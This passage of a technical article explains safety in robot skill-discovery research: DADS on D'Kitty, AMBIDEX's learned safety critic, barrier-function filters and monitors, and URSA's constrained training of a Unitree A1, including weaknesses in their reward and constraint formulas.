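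The preference for predictable movements also discourages some stunts. Sharma and colleagues found that the simulated half-cheetah ran forwards and backwards but had little incentive to flip, because the landing was hard to predict. Their Ant rarely turned over. But the preference promotes safety only indirectly, because a robot that crashed onto its side the same way every time would also be predictable.

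Designers also need to be able to predict, before training, which skills will appear, and DADS does not make this possible. Sharma and colleagues say that without an external reward they have limited control over what emerges. In *DADS*, a blog post about both papers, Sharma (2020) calls this kind of unsupervised learning "a severely under-constrained problem". A great many sets of movements would earn the reward, since the movements only have to differ from one another and repeat well.

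The model learns from what the robot has already done, so its forecasts are poorest at the start of training, when the robot's movements are most erratic. It can predict that a skill will carry the robot two metres to the left only after the robot has practised going left many times.

### Three days in a walled area

The team built a walled area of 4 metres by 4 metres and put two D'Kitties in it. Five cameras tracked eight small lights on each robot's back. Three cables ran to each robot, for power, data and the lights, and an overhead support kept the cables from tangling. Each skill was a pair of numbers between −1 and 1, so the robots had a continuous range of skills rather than a fixed list. A robot used one skill throughout each episode, which lasted up to 200 steps, or 20 seconds.

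Training took 20 hours spread over three days, including maintenance, and produced about 300,000 steps. At ten steps a second, that is about 8 hours and 20 minutes of movement for the two robots combined, so they were practising for less than half of the 20 hours.

The abilities came in a clear order:

- In the first hour, the robots learned to stay upright.
- For the next few hours they moved about almost at random. The reward stayed low because the movements had little to do with the value of *z*.
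- After five or six hours a regular gait appeared, though the direction was still haphazard, and the reward began to rise.
- A few hours later, particular values of *z* began to produce particular directions, and the reward rose fast.
- By about 16 hours a robot could reliably walk in several directions and was adding more.

D'Kitty learned different gaits for different directions, although nobody had planned this and the reward did not require it. According to the team, the cables and harness pulled on the robot in ways the simulator had left out, which favoured several simple, reliable gaits. A designer who had studied only the simulation would have had no reason to expect these gaits.

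Sharma and colleagues tested the robot in 20 trials, each using one randomly chosen skill from start to finish. In 10 seconds the robot travelled 2.17 metres on average, with a spread of 0.59 metres. It fell in one trial (5%), but 20 trials are too few to estimate the true rate precisely. The figure also does not cover falls caused by switching between skills.

### Walking to a goal

The team then gave D'Kitty a downstream task: walk to a box marked with lights. This needed no further training, because a planner could use the skill-dynamics model to try out skills on paper. The planner invents a number of plans, each a short sequence of skills, and the model predicts the path that each would produce. A score for the task, such as closeness to the goal, then ranks the paths. The planner blends the plans into a new one using

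$$\mu_i = \frac{\sum_{k} e^{\gamma r_k}\, z_{k,i}}{\sum_{k} e^{\gamma r_k}}$$

where *z*ₖ,ᵢ is the *i*-th skill in plan *k*, *r*ₖ is that plan's score and γ sets how strongly the better plans dominate. With γ at 10, a plan that scores −1.0 gets about seven times the weight of one that scores −1.2. After several rounds of this, the robot runs the first skill of the blended plan for a moment and the planner starts again from wherever the robot has got to. In the 2019 simulations, the planner typically tried 50 plans per round for ten rounds and held each skill for ten steps.

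The most useful safety feature of DADS is that a program can inspect a route before the robot takes it. If somebody marked part of the floor as forbidden, the planner could reject any path that crossed it. But D'Kitty's model predicts only the robot's position, so it can't predict whether a gait will scrape a leg or overheat a motor, and it doesn't account for a person who steps into the path. The team published examples of successful walks to the box but no success rate, so it is hard to tell how reliable even the position predictions were.

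### The work that people still did

The team's decision to restrict the skill-dynamics model to the robot's *x* and *y* coordinates on the floor was probably the most important human decision in the experiment. It meant the robot could earn reward only by going to different places, not by holding different poses in one spot. For ROBEL's three-fingered hand, which they trained only in simulation, they chose the angle of a valve instead, and the hand learned to turn the valve both ways when it might otherwise have just waved its fingers.

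These choices did much of what a task reward does. A person who picks floor position is more or less asking for locomotion, without specifying the direction or how the robot should move. Safety plays no part in the choice, as with the Ant's centre of mass in DIAYN.

The 25-degree rule came closer to being a safety measure because it ended the episode, just as falling did for DIAYN's hopper. Sharma and colleagues say D'Kitty learned to stay upright first because it was trying to prolong its episodes. This skill therefore came from a rule people had written. The rule also excluded some harmless skills. According to Ahn and colleagues, D'Kitty is symmetrical and can walk just as well upside down, but under this rule walking upside down counts as a fall.

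Ending the episode does not stop a fall, and at 25 degrees the robot may already be falling. It discourages falls only over time, and when most steps carry a negative reward, a robot gets a higher total by falling immediately, because that ends the episode. The layeredrl library addresses this by adding a constant, 1 by default, to every reward. Its documentation recommends doing so when a robot could end an episode early but shouldn't.

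The limit on motor power was the only direct restraint on the robot. Random exploration loosened screws and sometimes wore out motors, and the team found that capping the motors' drive at about 51% of the maximum avoided the need to replace them. The cap applied to every movement, including unforeseen ones, and it worked from the first minute, when the skill-dynamics model was still useless. It resembles the low climbing frames in van Lier and colleagues' playground.

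Breakages are normal in this kind of research. Ahn and colleagues report that 29 motors broke in about 14,000 hours of training, roughly one every 480 hours. That total covers two sites and both kinds of ROBEL robot, and includes training done while they were still developing the design. Screws came loose more often than motors broke, because repeated impacts make the whole machine vibrate. The robots are modular, so motors are easy to replace.

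Movement can also strain a robot's motors without breaking them. ROBEL counts how often a joint comes near the end of its range or exceeds its limits on speed or current. In one test, two learning algorithms succeeded in turning an object with the three-fingered hand, but both often exceeded these limits. Sharma and colleagues measured distance and falls instead, so it is unclear how much D'Kitty's successful gaits strained its joints.

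### Resets, collisions and a shortage of floor

The robot had to be set upright after a fall. The team tried a scripted routine, which was slow and did not work from every position. They also tried a detector that let training continue if the robot was upright and otherwise waited for a person to right it. This was faster, but a person had to be present. The detector also sometimes let training resume too early, so the team had to write a filter for the resulting bad episodes. The paper does not give the number of resets. At no more than 200 steps per episode, 300,000 steps is at least 1,500 episodes, though many would have ended with the robot still standing.

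Resets mainly kept the training going. They made the experiment safer only by keeping a person nearby who could see what the robots were doing.

That proved necessary, because the dangers changed as the robots improved. At first, when they could hardly move, the main problem was wear. Once they could walk, they could also collide, and that risk kept growing. About two fifths of the way through, the team removed one robot. Each policy received information only about its own robot's position, tilt, joints and last action, so the robots could not have learned to avoid each other, or a visitor's foot, in any sensible way.

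Removing one of the two robots was a crude safeguard, but it worked well. It eliminated the hazard, whatever skills the remaining robot went on to learn. However, it halved the number of robots in the experiment and relied on people noticing that a set-up that had been fine on the first day was becoming risky.

The remaining D'Kitty then ran out of room. At the speed it reached by the end, it would have travelled 4.3 metres in a 20-second episode, more than the width of the original area. Returning it to the middle was harder than standing it up, and the cameras tracked it badly near the edges. Halfway through training, the team enlarged the area as far as it could and recalibrated the cameras. Later, the team cut the episodes from 200 steps to 100, then to 80 and finally to 60, which was short enough to start harming the learning. Training stopped at 20 hours because the floor was too small,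 although the reward was still rising. More training would probably have produced more skills that nobody had seen yet.

### The Minitaur that trained almost alone

A few months earlier, Ha and colleagues had taken the opposite approach with their Minitaur, keeping the task rewards but trying to train without people in the room. In one run they trained four policies at once, for walking forwards, walking backwards, turning left and turning right. That took 320,000 steps, close to D'Kitty's total, although each of the Minitaur's steps was about a fifth as long.

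The scheduler that steered the Minitaur back to the middle of the floor depended on each direction having its own reward. It worked early in training because even a partly trained policy usually moved the robot a little in the right direction. When D'Kitty's training began, no value of *z* corresponded to a particular movement, so a scheduler would have had no basis for choosing one. In this respect, dropping the task reward made the robot harder to train unattended, although later in training the skill-dynamics model could in principle have guided the choice.

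Floor space limited the Minitaur too. It needed 20 to 30 manual resets when it trained on a soft mattress or on doormats, which Ha and colleagues attributed largely to the smaller training areas. Their system handled the edge of the floor differently. It ended an episode when the robot was about to leave the area but did not count this as a failure, so the robot was not penalised for walking well.

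The two projects also treated falls differently. Ha and colleagues trained a separate critic to estimate how close the robot's tilt would come to its limits, and their program adjusted the weight of that estimate during training. D'Kitty had only the rule that ended the episode. A later project combined the two approaches, and a real Unitree A1 robot found its own gaits under a safety constraint.

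## AMBIDEX: a two-armed robot trained to avoid unsafe states

*Safety-Aware Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2023) added a safety critic to skill discovery. The critic is a learned function that estimates how likely the robot's current behaviour is to lead to any of a list of unsafe states. D'Kitty's training included no such estimate for falls. The team, from the South Korean robotics laboratory NAVER Labs and its European branch, trained and tested AMBIDEX entirely in simulation. AMBIDEX, a robot with two arms and 14 joints, learned skills for handling a box on a table without a task reward.

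### A reward for moving a box, and five rules

The variety reward came from LSD, the method that rewards a robot for changing its state as much as possible. The team based the reward only on the box's position and orientation, so AMBIDEX earned more for moving the box farther and nothing for just waving its arms. They hoped it would learn skills such as pushing, grasping, flipping and rotating. But the reward also encouraged AMBIDEX to shove the box off the table, an accident the designers could have predicted before training began.

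To discourage it, they wrote an indicator *I*(*s*), which equals 1 if state *s* breaks any of five rules and 0 otherwise:

| What the rule covers | Unsafe when | Rough equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Joint position | Beyond 95% of the joint's physical limit | Almost at the end stop |
| Joint speed | Above 10 radians per second | 1.6 turns per second |
| Contact force on the robot | 100 newtons or more | The weight of 10 kilograms |
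| Hand speed | Above 2 metres per second | A slow jog |
| Position of the box | Outside the robot's reachable workspace | Pushed too far away to retrieve |

Writing this list was the main safety work left for people. The team wanted to write it once and build it into the skills, so nobody would have to deal with safety again when training the robot for a new task.

Training ran on 16,000 simulated copies of the robot, table and box, at 100 steps per second. Each episode lasted three seconds, and the program picked a new random skill every second, so the robot also practised switching between skills. One round of episodes across all the copies adds up to more than 13 hours of movement, longer than D'Kitty moved in its whole training. Training took less than 12 hours on one graphics card.

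### Estimating danger in advance

The indicator changes to 1 only when the box is already out of reach, which is too late to correct the push that sent it there. The safety critic, an idea that Kim's team took from Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, passes the warning back to earlier steps. For an action *a* in state *s*, it satisfies

$$Q_{\text{safe}}(s,a) = I(s) + (1 - I(s))\;\gamma\;\mathbb{E}\left[Q_{\text{safe}}(s',a')\right]$$

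where *s′* and *a′* are the next state and action, 𝔼 is the average over what might happen next, and γ is a discount between 0 and 1 that makes distant dangers count for less. In an unsafe state the value is 1. In any other state it is γ times the average value one step later.

Suppose a hard shove is certain to put the box out of reach in three steps, and γ is 0.9. Working backwards from the unsafe state:

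- At the unsafe state, the value is 1.
- One step earlier, it is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9.
- Two steps earlier, it is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.
- Three steps earlier, when the robot begins the shove, it is 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729.

If the shove had only a 50% chance of ending this way and were otherwise harmless, the value would be half as large, about 0.36.

The critic, a neural network, learns these values from recorded steps by adjusting its estimate for each step towards the right-hand side of the equation. Its training data must include failures, so the simulated robot has to break the rules many times before the critic is useful.

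The result is not quite a probability, because with a discount γ of 0.9, a failure certain to happen in three steps scores 0.729 instead of 1. The choice of discount matters a lot at 100 steps per second. A failure certain to happen in half a second would score only 0.005 with γ at 0.9, but 0.61 with γ at 0.99. Kim and colleagues do not state which discount they used.

They also write the critic as a discounted sum over all future unsafe states, but this matches the equation above only if an episode ends at the first unsafe state, as it did in Srinivasan and colleagues' work. If the box stayed out of reach for two steps, the equation would still give 0.729, but the sum would be 0.729 + 0.656 = 1.385, which is too large to be a probability.

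### Putting a price on risk

The training has to maximise variety while keeping the estimated risk below a tolerated level, ε. It does this with a Lagrange multiplier, λ, which works as an adjustable price for breaking a constraint:

$$\max_{\theta}\;\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\,Q_{\text{skill}}(s,a,z) - \lambda\left(Q_{\text{safe}}(s,a) - \varepsilon\right)\right]$$

Here θ stands for the policy's settings, and *Q*<sub>skill</sub> estimates how much variety reward an action will lead to. Suppose ε is 0.1 and λ is currently 2. The penalty for the shove in the example is then 2 × (0.729 − 0.1) = 1.258. If the shove is worth 1.0 in variety reward, its total is −0.258. A gentle push with no risk and a variety reward of 0.4 scores 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6, so training favours the gentle push.

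With λ at 0.5, the shove would score higher than the gentle push, 0.69 to 0.45. But the program raises λ while the average estimated risk is above ε, and lowers it, though never below zero, once the risk falls below ε. In this example, the gentle push scores higher once λ passes 0.82.

An adjustable penalty closes the loophole in Cui and colleagues' fixed collision penalty, at least on average, because λ rises until shoving is no longer worthwhile. It also lets engineers choose how much risk to accept, which is more natural than choosing how many points to deduct for a collision. In one of Srinivasan and colleagues' simulations, an agent had to reach a goal on the far side of two lava pits. It walked all the way around them when ε was 0.05 and took the short route between them when ε was 0.2.

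### What the constraint achieved

Kim and colleagues call an episode unsafe if it breaks any of the five rules even once. They report a "safety rate", which they mistakenly define as the ratio of *unsafe* episodes and, in the same sentence, as one minus the probability of failure. Only the second definition fits the results, so a safety rate of 90% means that 90% of episodes were safe.

Without the constraint, the learned skills constantly pushed the box out of reach and pressed with more than 100 newtons. With it, the box stayed within reach and the forces stayed below the limit in the random skill sequences the team examined. Lower values of ε gave higher safety rates. The safest robots did not earn noticeably less variety reward than the others, although the team doubts that this would hold for other robots, rewards or rules.

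The researchers then changed how the skills were combined. Switching skills more or less often than in training made almost no difference to the safety rate. Running the robot for longer than the three seconds it had trained on gradually lowered the rate, but it stayed above 90%.

For the downstream tasks, a second policy learned to choose skills that would turn the box to a target orientation, move it to a target position, or do both. Its reward was simply how close the box was to the target. The team compared three approaches:

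| | Safety | Speed of learning |
|---|---|---|
| Skills learned with the constraint | High | Fastest |
| Skills learned without it | Almost no safe episodes | Second |
| No skills; task and safety learned together from scratch | Lower than with constrained skills | Slowest |

A whole episode counts as unsafe if a hand reaches 2.1 metres per second for a hundredth of a second, just as it would if the hand delivered a crushing blow. The near-zero rate of safe episodes for unconstrained skills therefore does not mean that nearly every episode was dangerous.

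Adding rules made the robot learn faster, which Kim and colleagues suggest is because the rules left fewer actions to search through. The rule about the box may also have helped directly, because the robot can't practise moving the box to a target after pushing it out of reach. Kim and colleagues found that rules suited to all the tasks can speed up learning. Repeating the comparison without the box rule would help separate the two explanations. The comparison with learning from scratch also favours the skills, because they had up to 12 hours of training before the tasks began.

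### Are the skills "inherently safe"?

The paper describes its goal as skills that are "inherently safe to be composed", and the project page adds that a person can safely steer the robot by choosing skills, with no further training. An earlier workshop version, *Safety-Guaranteed Skill Discovery for Robot Manipulation Tasks*, claimed "safety guarantees". The later version rightly drops this claim from its title and abstract, because the method makes safe behavior more likely but does not guarantee it.

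The constraint in the paper's formal problem limits the average share of time spent in unsafe states, and that share can be tiny even when every episode is unsafe. For example, a robot that broke a rule for exactly one step in each 300-step episode would be in an unsafe state only 0.33% of the time. It would satisfy a 1% limit with a safety rate of zero. The constraint therefore does not guarantee the high safety rates that the team measured.

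The limit also applies to skills picked at random, whereas a task policy picks the skills that earn the most reward. If 2% of the skills always broke a rule and the rest never did, a robot that chose one skill at random per episode would be safe 98% of the time. But if one of the unsafe skills moved the box fastest, a task policy might choose it every time. The high safety rates in the three downstream tasks show that this did not happen there, although all three involved the same box and table.

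Combining skills is safe in principle only under an absolute ban. If no skill ever takes a forbidden action in any state, no sequence of skills can contain one. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (Lin and Brown, 2026) uses a similar idea for skills learned from human judgements, and models the ideal penalty for an unsafe action as infinite. The reasoning fails when a limit tolerates a little risk. Suppose a robot may make one hard contact every two seconds, and has two skills that each last two seconds. Skill A makes its contact in the first half and skill B in the second half. Each skill stays within the limit, but a robot that runs the first half of A and then the second half of B makes two contacts.

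Next, the safety critic can be wrong. Srinivasan and colleagues proved that a policy restricted by a safety critic stays within its risk limit throughout later training, but they needed four assumptions:

- The critic's estimates are correct for everything the robot has experienced.
- Any action that can lead directly to a failure does so with a probability above ε.
- The earlier training covers every state and action that comes up later.
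- Every safe state offers at least one action that leads to another safe state.

They made these assumptions only for the proof, not for their experiments. The third is especially hard to meet outside the laboratory. The last can fail too, since a box already sliding off the table may be impossible to stop.

A longer episode gives the robot more chances to break a rule even if its skills are as reliable as before, which makes the fall in safety over longer runs less worrying. But small risks add up. If 99% of three-second episodes were safe, a robot working without a break would still break a rule in about 12 episodes an hour. Whether that is acceptable depends on the consequences, and for most of AMBIDEX's rules, slightly exceeding the limit would probably have none.

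The simulator might also be wrong about friction or contact forces, and Kim and colleagues leave the move to a real robot for future work. The closest test on real hardware is *SLAC* (Hu, Stone and Martín-Martín, 2025), which used a simple, inaccurate simulator to learn varied skills, with an added reward for avoiding unsafe behaviour. A real two-armed robot on wheels then learned tasks by choosing among those skills, in under an hour per task and without demonstrations. Hu and colleagues argue that a simulator can correctly show which surfaces the robot can reach and which areas are dangerous, even if it is wrong about how a sponge bends.

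This division of the work is sensible, but it corrects some errors better than others. The robot will learn to replace a skill that sweeps badly on the real floor, because the task reward will be low. But it will learn to avoid a skill that presses harder on the real table than it did in simulation only if the task reward includes force. *From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities* (2025) addressed safety more directly by applying a safety constraint while a real Unitree A1 discovered its skills.

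### Checking each action before the robot takes it

After training, nothing checks AMBIDEX's actions, so its safety depends entirely on the skills it learned. A runtime filter, by contrast, sits between the policy and the motors and changes any action that would be unsafe.

Srinivasan and colleagues used their critic to filter a robot's actions as it learned a new task. The program drew several possible actions, discarded those above the risk limit and picked from the rest. If every action was too risky, it took the least risky one. A simulated Minitaur that had learned to walk at 0.3 metres per second fell in about 5% of its attempts as it learned to walk at 0.4 with the critic, and about three times as often without it. When a robotic hand turned a cube, the filter prevented drops but sometimes made the hand too cautious to do well.

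Filters can also rest on a mathematical model instead of a learned estimate. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, describe the standard approach. Engineers choose a function *h*(*x*) that is zero or positive in every safe state *x* and negative in every unsafe one, such as the distance to an obstacle. The filter then finds the action *u* that solves

$$\min_{u}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\,\|u - k(x)\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot h(x,u) \ge -\alpha(h(x))$$

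where *k*(*x*) is the action the policy asked for, *ḣ* is how fast *h* is changing, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. In words, the filter changes the requested action as little as possible while limiting how fast the robot may approach the boundary.

Suppose α(*h*) = 2*h* and the program controls the hand's speed directly. At 20 centimetres from an obstacle, the hand may approach at up to 0.4 metres per second. At 5 centimetres the limit is 0.1, and at the boundary it is zero. If the policy outputs a speed of 0.3 metres per second at 20 centimetres, the filter leaves it unchanged.

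If *h* meets the technical conditions, a robot that starts in the safe set never leaves it. This guarantee is far stronger than a low average risk, and it holds whatever skill is running, including one that nobody has reviewed. It requires an accurate model of how each action changes the robot's state, and motors that are always strong enough to satisfy the constraint. Noise and modelling errors can still push the robot out of the safe set, but enforcing the same condition then brings it back.

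Kim and colleagues chose a safety critic because a barrier function that keeps a box within reach would need a model of how the box slides, tips and catches on the robot's fingers. Keeping a hand away from a wall is simpler, since the barrier function needs only the positions of the hand and the wall.

*VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) added a barrier filter called AEGIS to a robot arm controlled by a large vision-and-language model. A second model identifies the most important obstacle in the scene. Software then encloses that obstacle and the robot's hand in ellipsoids and keeps the ellipsoids apart. In simulation, the filter increased the rate of collision-free episodes by more than 50% and task success by nearly 10%.

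Their theorem guarantees that the hand will not hit the obstacle, provided that the model picks the right obstacle and the ellipsoid encloses all of it. The guarantee does not cover the robot's elbow or a second obstacle. The ellipsoid can also easily fail to enclose the whole obstacle, because the software removes stray measurements by discarding the 20% of points farthest from the object's centre, which could leave out a jug's spout.

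Recent filters try to do without a hand-built model by learning from camera images, and they have now had tests on real arms:

- Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, had an arm pick up an open bag without spilling it. A filter that switched abruptly to a backup policy prevented spills but also stopped the arm from lifting the bag. A smoother filter, which adjusted the arm's own actions, raised the rate of safe success from 38% to 80%.
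- Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, compared four filters in 480 runs on an arm that tips a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. When the arm suddenly jerked the tomato out of the pan, two of the filters mostly failed to prevent a miss. Cao and Bansal's own filter, which grows more cautious whenever the arm's predictions turn out to be wrong, prevented most of them.

Nakamura and colleagues also pointed out that a critic trained only on cautious behaviour has few examples of the actions a task policy will propose, so its estimates are least accurate for the actions a filter has to judge. They fixed this by training the critic on both cautious behaviour and task behaviour. The same problem would affect AMBIDEX's critic if somebody reused it as a filter, because it learned from AMBIDEX's own skills and might misjudge the actions of a different controller.

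Cao and Bansal show that a learned model's confidence can be misleading. In simulation, they placed a slippery patch on the floor that made a car move 1.5 times as fast as it had in training. One rival filter compares several predictions and becomes cautious when they disagree. On the patch, its predictions agreed but were all wrong, and the car crashed. Cao and Bansal's filter avoided the crash by comparing predictions with camera images. However, it can react only after the first wrong prediction, and they offer no formal guarantee of safety.

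A filter would rarely need to correct a constrained set of skills, so the two could work well together. But an intervention can leave the robot in a state its policy never encountered in training. In Cao and Bansal's simulations with an arm, their filter prevented many failures but left more tasks unfinished, because the policy had not learned to continue after an interruption.

### Hazards nobody listed

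A safety constraint covers only what its designers thought to include. None of AMBIDEX's five rules covers a glass of water beside the box, and the simulated table never had one. A skill that sweeps the box across the table at 1.5 metres per second, with 40 newtons of force, would break no rule if it knocked the glass over or pinned a child's finger against the table.

Adding a safety rule is often not enough. To learn to avoid people, the robot would also need sensors that detect them and training scenes that contain them. AMBIDEX's skill policy and critic receive only the state of the box and of the robot's own joints, so even a perfect critic could not detect a danger to a person.

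The list can also leave out hazards the designers know about. Kim and colleagues say in their introduction that collisions between the robot's own parts should be strictly prevented, but none of the five rules covers them. The force limit would probably catch a hard collision between the two arms, but not a light scrape.

Other rules forbid too much. The rule about the box makes sense for tidying a table, but Kim and colleagues acknowledge that it would rule out throwing, which was the task in Cao and Bansal's experiment. If the bin in that experiment had stood beyond the arm's reach, AMBIDEX's rule would have counted every successful throw as a failure. Changing the rule would mean training the skills again. In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) point out that most filters have the same limitation, and they trained one that accepts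 rules in ordinary language. It reduced violations, but generalized only partly to rules that were not in its training.

A yes-or-no indicator also gives all failures the same score. Contacts of 101 newtons and 3,000 newtons both count as 1, so the robot has no reason to prefer the milder one. *Failing Gracefully* (Nguyen, Ghani and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure for household robots that combines the probability of an accident with its severity. This would help a robot choose between known dangers, but somebody still has to decide how bad each outcome is.

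Monitors that look for anything abnormal don't need a list of hazards. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes one called Sentinel, which checks whether a robot's actions are consistent from moment to moment while a vision-and-language model checks its progress. In simulation and on real robots, Sentinel detected more than 97% of failures of types that had not been specified in advance. But it needs recordings of successful runs and a description of the task. A robot that is still discovering its skills has no task to succeed at, and a skill that reliably knocks over a glass would look consistent. A person watching that skill would notice the problem immediately, but only if there was a glass on the table.

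## Unitree A1: learning varied gaits on a real robot under a safety constraint

D'Kitty learned on real hardware with little protection against falls, while AMBIDEX learned under a safety constraint but only in simulation. *From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities*, a paper from Imperial College London, describes URSA (Unsupervised Real-world Skill Acquisition), a method that combines learning on real hardware with a safety constraint. Using URSA, a Unitree A1 robot dog developed a range of gaits in five hours of real practice, without a simulator and with a constraint against tipping over. The team then disabled some of the robot's joints to test whether having many gaits would help it keep walking.

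### A skill space learned from the robot's own data

In URSA, *z* describes a movement, whereas in DIAYN it is a label that has no meaning before training. A feature function φ summarises what the robot is doing at one moment, and the skill is the average of that summary over time. If φ recorded which feet are on the ground, the skill (0.8, 0.3, 0.8, 0.3) would be a gait that keeps the left feet on the ground 80% of the time and the right feet 30%, probably a limp.

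In their main experiment, the researchers learned φ with an autoencoder, a network trained to compress its input and then reconstruct it, instead of choosing φ by hand. The autoencoder reduced the robot's twelve joint angles and torso height to two numbers, so each skill is a point on a plane.

URSA's repertoire holds 4,096 such points. Once it is full, the program temporarily adds each new point, measures the distance from every point to its nearest neighbour, and removes the most crowded one. The collection therefore spreads over the movements the robot has managed so far. Many points are too close together to count as separate skills, and the team aimed for 512 distinct ones.

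Every 250 steps, or 12.5 seconds, the program picks a stored point at random, adds some noise and hands the result to the policy as its next target. The policy then tries to solve

$$\max\; V(s,z) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|(1-\gamma)\,\psi(s,z) - z\| \le \delta \quad \text{and} \quad C(s,z) \le 0$$

where *V* is the expected future reward, (1 − γ)ψ is the predicted average of the robot's features, δ is a tolerance and *C* is the expected total of a safety cost. In words, the robot should come close enough to the requested skill, stay safe, and collect as much reward as it can within those limits.

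### Practice inside a learned world model

Five hours at 20 steps a second is 360,000 steps, not many more than D'Kitty took. URSA learns more from them by using a world model, a network that learns from the robot's records to predict what will happen next. URSA builds on *DayDreamer* (Wu, Escontrela and colleagues, 2022), which taught an A1 to walk in about an hour. While the robot moves, a second process keeps improving the world model and trains the policy on sequences it predicts. In URSA, each predicted sequence lasts 15 steps, or three quarters of a second, and training uses 1,024 of them at a time.

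Falls imagined by the world model can't damage the robot, but the model can't predict falls well until the robot has had some real ones. Wu and colleagues started their A1 on its back. It rolled over within five minutes and stood up about 20 minutes later, but it still sometimes fell onto its back as training continued.

URSA found a wide range of gaits, including some that keep the torso close to the ground and some agile walks. In simulation, its skills covered four times as many combinations of average joint angles as the two comparison methods, DayDreamer and DOMiNiC. DayDreamer learns a single gait. DOMiNiC learned eight gaits and requires each to earn at least 90% of the best possible reward.

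### The cost constraint

URSA has two separate safeguards. One is the condition *C* ≤ 0, which applies to every skill. For the main experiment, the team defined the cost of a state as

$$c = 0.7 - r_{\text{upr}}$$

where *r*<sub>upr</sub> is a score for being upright, and counted a state as safe if that score was above 0.7. In DayDreamer the score is (cos θ + 1)/2, where θ is the robot's tilt, so it is 1 when the robot is upright, 0.5 when it lies on its side and 0 when it lies on its back. (Wu and colleagues print a minus sign instead of the plus, but the score could then never rise above zero.) If URSA uses the same formula, "safe" covers any tilt up to about 66 degrees. D'Kitty's limit was 25. At 66 degrees a robot dog has more or less fallen over already.

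There is a bigger problem with the total. *C* adds up all future costs, each discounted by a further factor of 0.995 per step:

$$C = \mathbb{E}\left[\,c_0 + 0.995\,c_1 + 0.995^2\,c_2 + \dots\right]$$

An upright robot has a cost of −0.3 per step, so it builds up credit that can pay for time spent in an unsafe state. This does not happen if safe states cost zero:

| What the robot does from now on | Total if upright costs −0.3 | Total if upright costs 0 |
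|---|---|---|
| Stands upright for good | −60 | 0 |
| Lies on its back for 1 second, then stands for good | −40.9 | 13.4 |
| Lies on its back for 3.5 seconds, then stands for good | −0.8 | 41.4 |
| Lies on its back for 4 seconds, then stands for good | 6.1 | 46.2 |

The constraint allows any total of zero or less, so under the first definition the robot can lie on its back for three and a half seconds and still satisfy it. It could also spend one second in every four on its back indefinitely.

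Because of this weakness in the formula, *C* ≤ 0 does not mean "never unsafe". There is no sign that the real robot exploited the weakness, and the reward also favours staying upright, because it includes *r*<sub>upr</sub> and counts speed only while that score is above 0.7.

The team used the second kind of cost in another experiment, where φ was simply the robot's forward and turning speed. A posture score above 0.7 adds nothing to the total cost, and any shortfall increases it. Because no cost is negative, the total is zero only if the robot never enters an unsafe state. This condition is far stricter than the one for the first kind of cost, and often impossible to meet. A robot already on its back can't meet it, and neither can one with any chance of falling. In those cases, training can only minimize the total, which for a fallen robot means getting up quickly.

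URSA enforces the constraint with a Lagrange multiplier, as AMBIDEX's training did, but a network sets a separate multiplier for each combination of state and skill. That deals with one of AMBIDEX's weaknesses, since a few dangerous skills can't hide behind a good average. The multipliers also stay between 0 and 1, and the policy maximises

$$J = (1-\lambda_1)(1-\lambda_2)\,V - \lambda_1(1-\lambda_2)\left(\|(1-\gamma)\psi - z\| - \delta\right) - \lambda_2\, C$$

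When the safety multiplier λ₂ reaches 1, the first two terms become zero and only safety counts, regardless of how much reward is available. But neural networks estimate both *C* and λ₂, so the robot may still fall in situations where those estimates are wrong.

### The repertoire filter

The other safeguard controls what enters the repertoire. At each step, the program stores the features only if the robot is in a safe state, so a posture the robot has held only while lying on its back never becomes a target for practice.

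The filter cannot ensure safety alone, because the autoencoder receives joint angles and torso height but not tilt. A robot crouching low could have almost the same features as a robot on its back with its legs in the same position. If the robot has ever crouched safely, that point is in the repertoire, and only the cost constraint discourages the robot from reaching it on its back.

The noise added to each target is typically a quarter of the whole repertoire's spread. If the 4,096 points lay on an even 64-by-64 grid, the noise would typically move a target by more than four grid squares along each axis. The robot therefore often practises targets that never passed the filter, including some outside the range of anything it has done. At the start of training, the repertoire is empty and the targets are random numbers.

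A stored point also describes only a single moment, but the robot has to sustain a skill over time. In the speed experiment, the robot followed faster targets less accurately, probably because it could reach some speeds briefly but not maintain them. Similarly, a posture that is safe in mid-stride may be unsafe to hold.

The filter steers practice towards postures that have been safe before, but never blocks an action. The team published no count of falls with or without either safeguard, so it is hard to judge how much each one helped. A comparison like Ha and colleagues', which looked at falls with and without tilt limits, would have been useful.

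### What was unsupervised

The robot learned its skill space, and nobody described a single gait to it. But it did have a task reward:

$$r = r_{\text{upr}} + \left[\,5\,r_{\text{forward}} - 0.5\,r_{\text{sideways}} - 0.5\,r_{\text{turning}}\right] - 0.001\,(\text{three smoothness penalties})$$

where the part in square brackets counts only while the robot is upright. The project page for *From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities* describes the skills as discovered "without explicit supervision" and, in the same sentence, as guided by a reward for forward velocity. D'Kitty had no such reward. URSA is better described as learning many ways to do one task, and this makes its skills easier to predict, since a designer can at least expect most of them to move the robot forwards.

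The team also found that the reward penalized sideways movement and turning too weakly, so the robot often strayed from a straight line. The reward did not distinguish useful gaits from ones that barely moved the robot.

People also shaped the skills by defining upright posture as safe and choosing the autoencoder's inputs. The researchers warn that choosing these inputs takes careful engineering, and that leaving out the rear leg joints, for example, would probably make rear leg movements less varied and the robot worse at coping with a damaged rear leg. It is hard to know in advance which inputs will matter.

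People also had to carry or steer the robot back whenever it left its training area. The workshop version of *From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities*, which reported only simulation results, called the method "reset-free". The later paper dropped that word from its title and acknowledges that the real experiment still needed human help. A simple routine for walking back to the middle might make this help unnecessary, as the scheduler did for the Minitaur.

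### Variety as protection against damage

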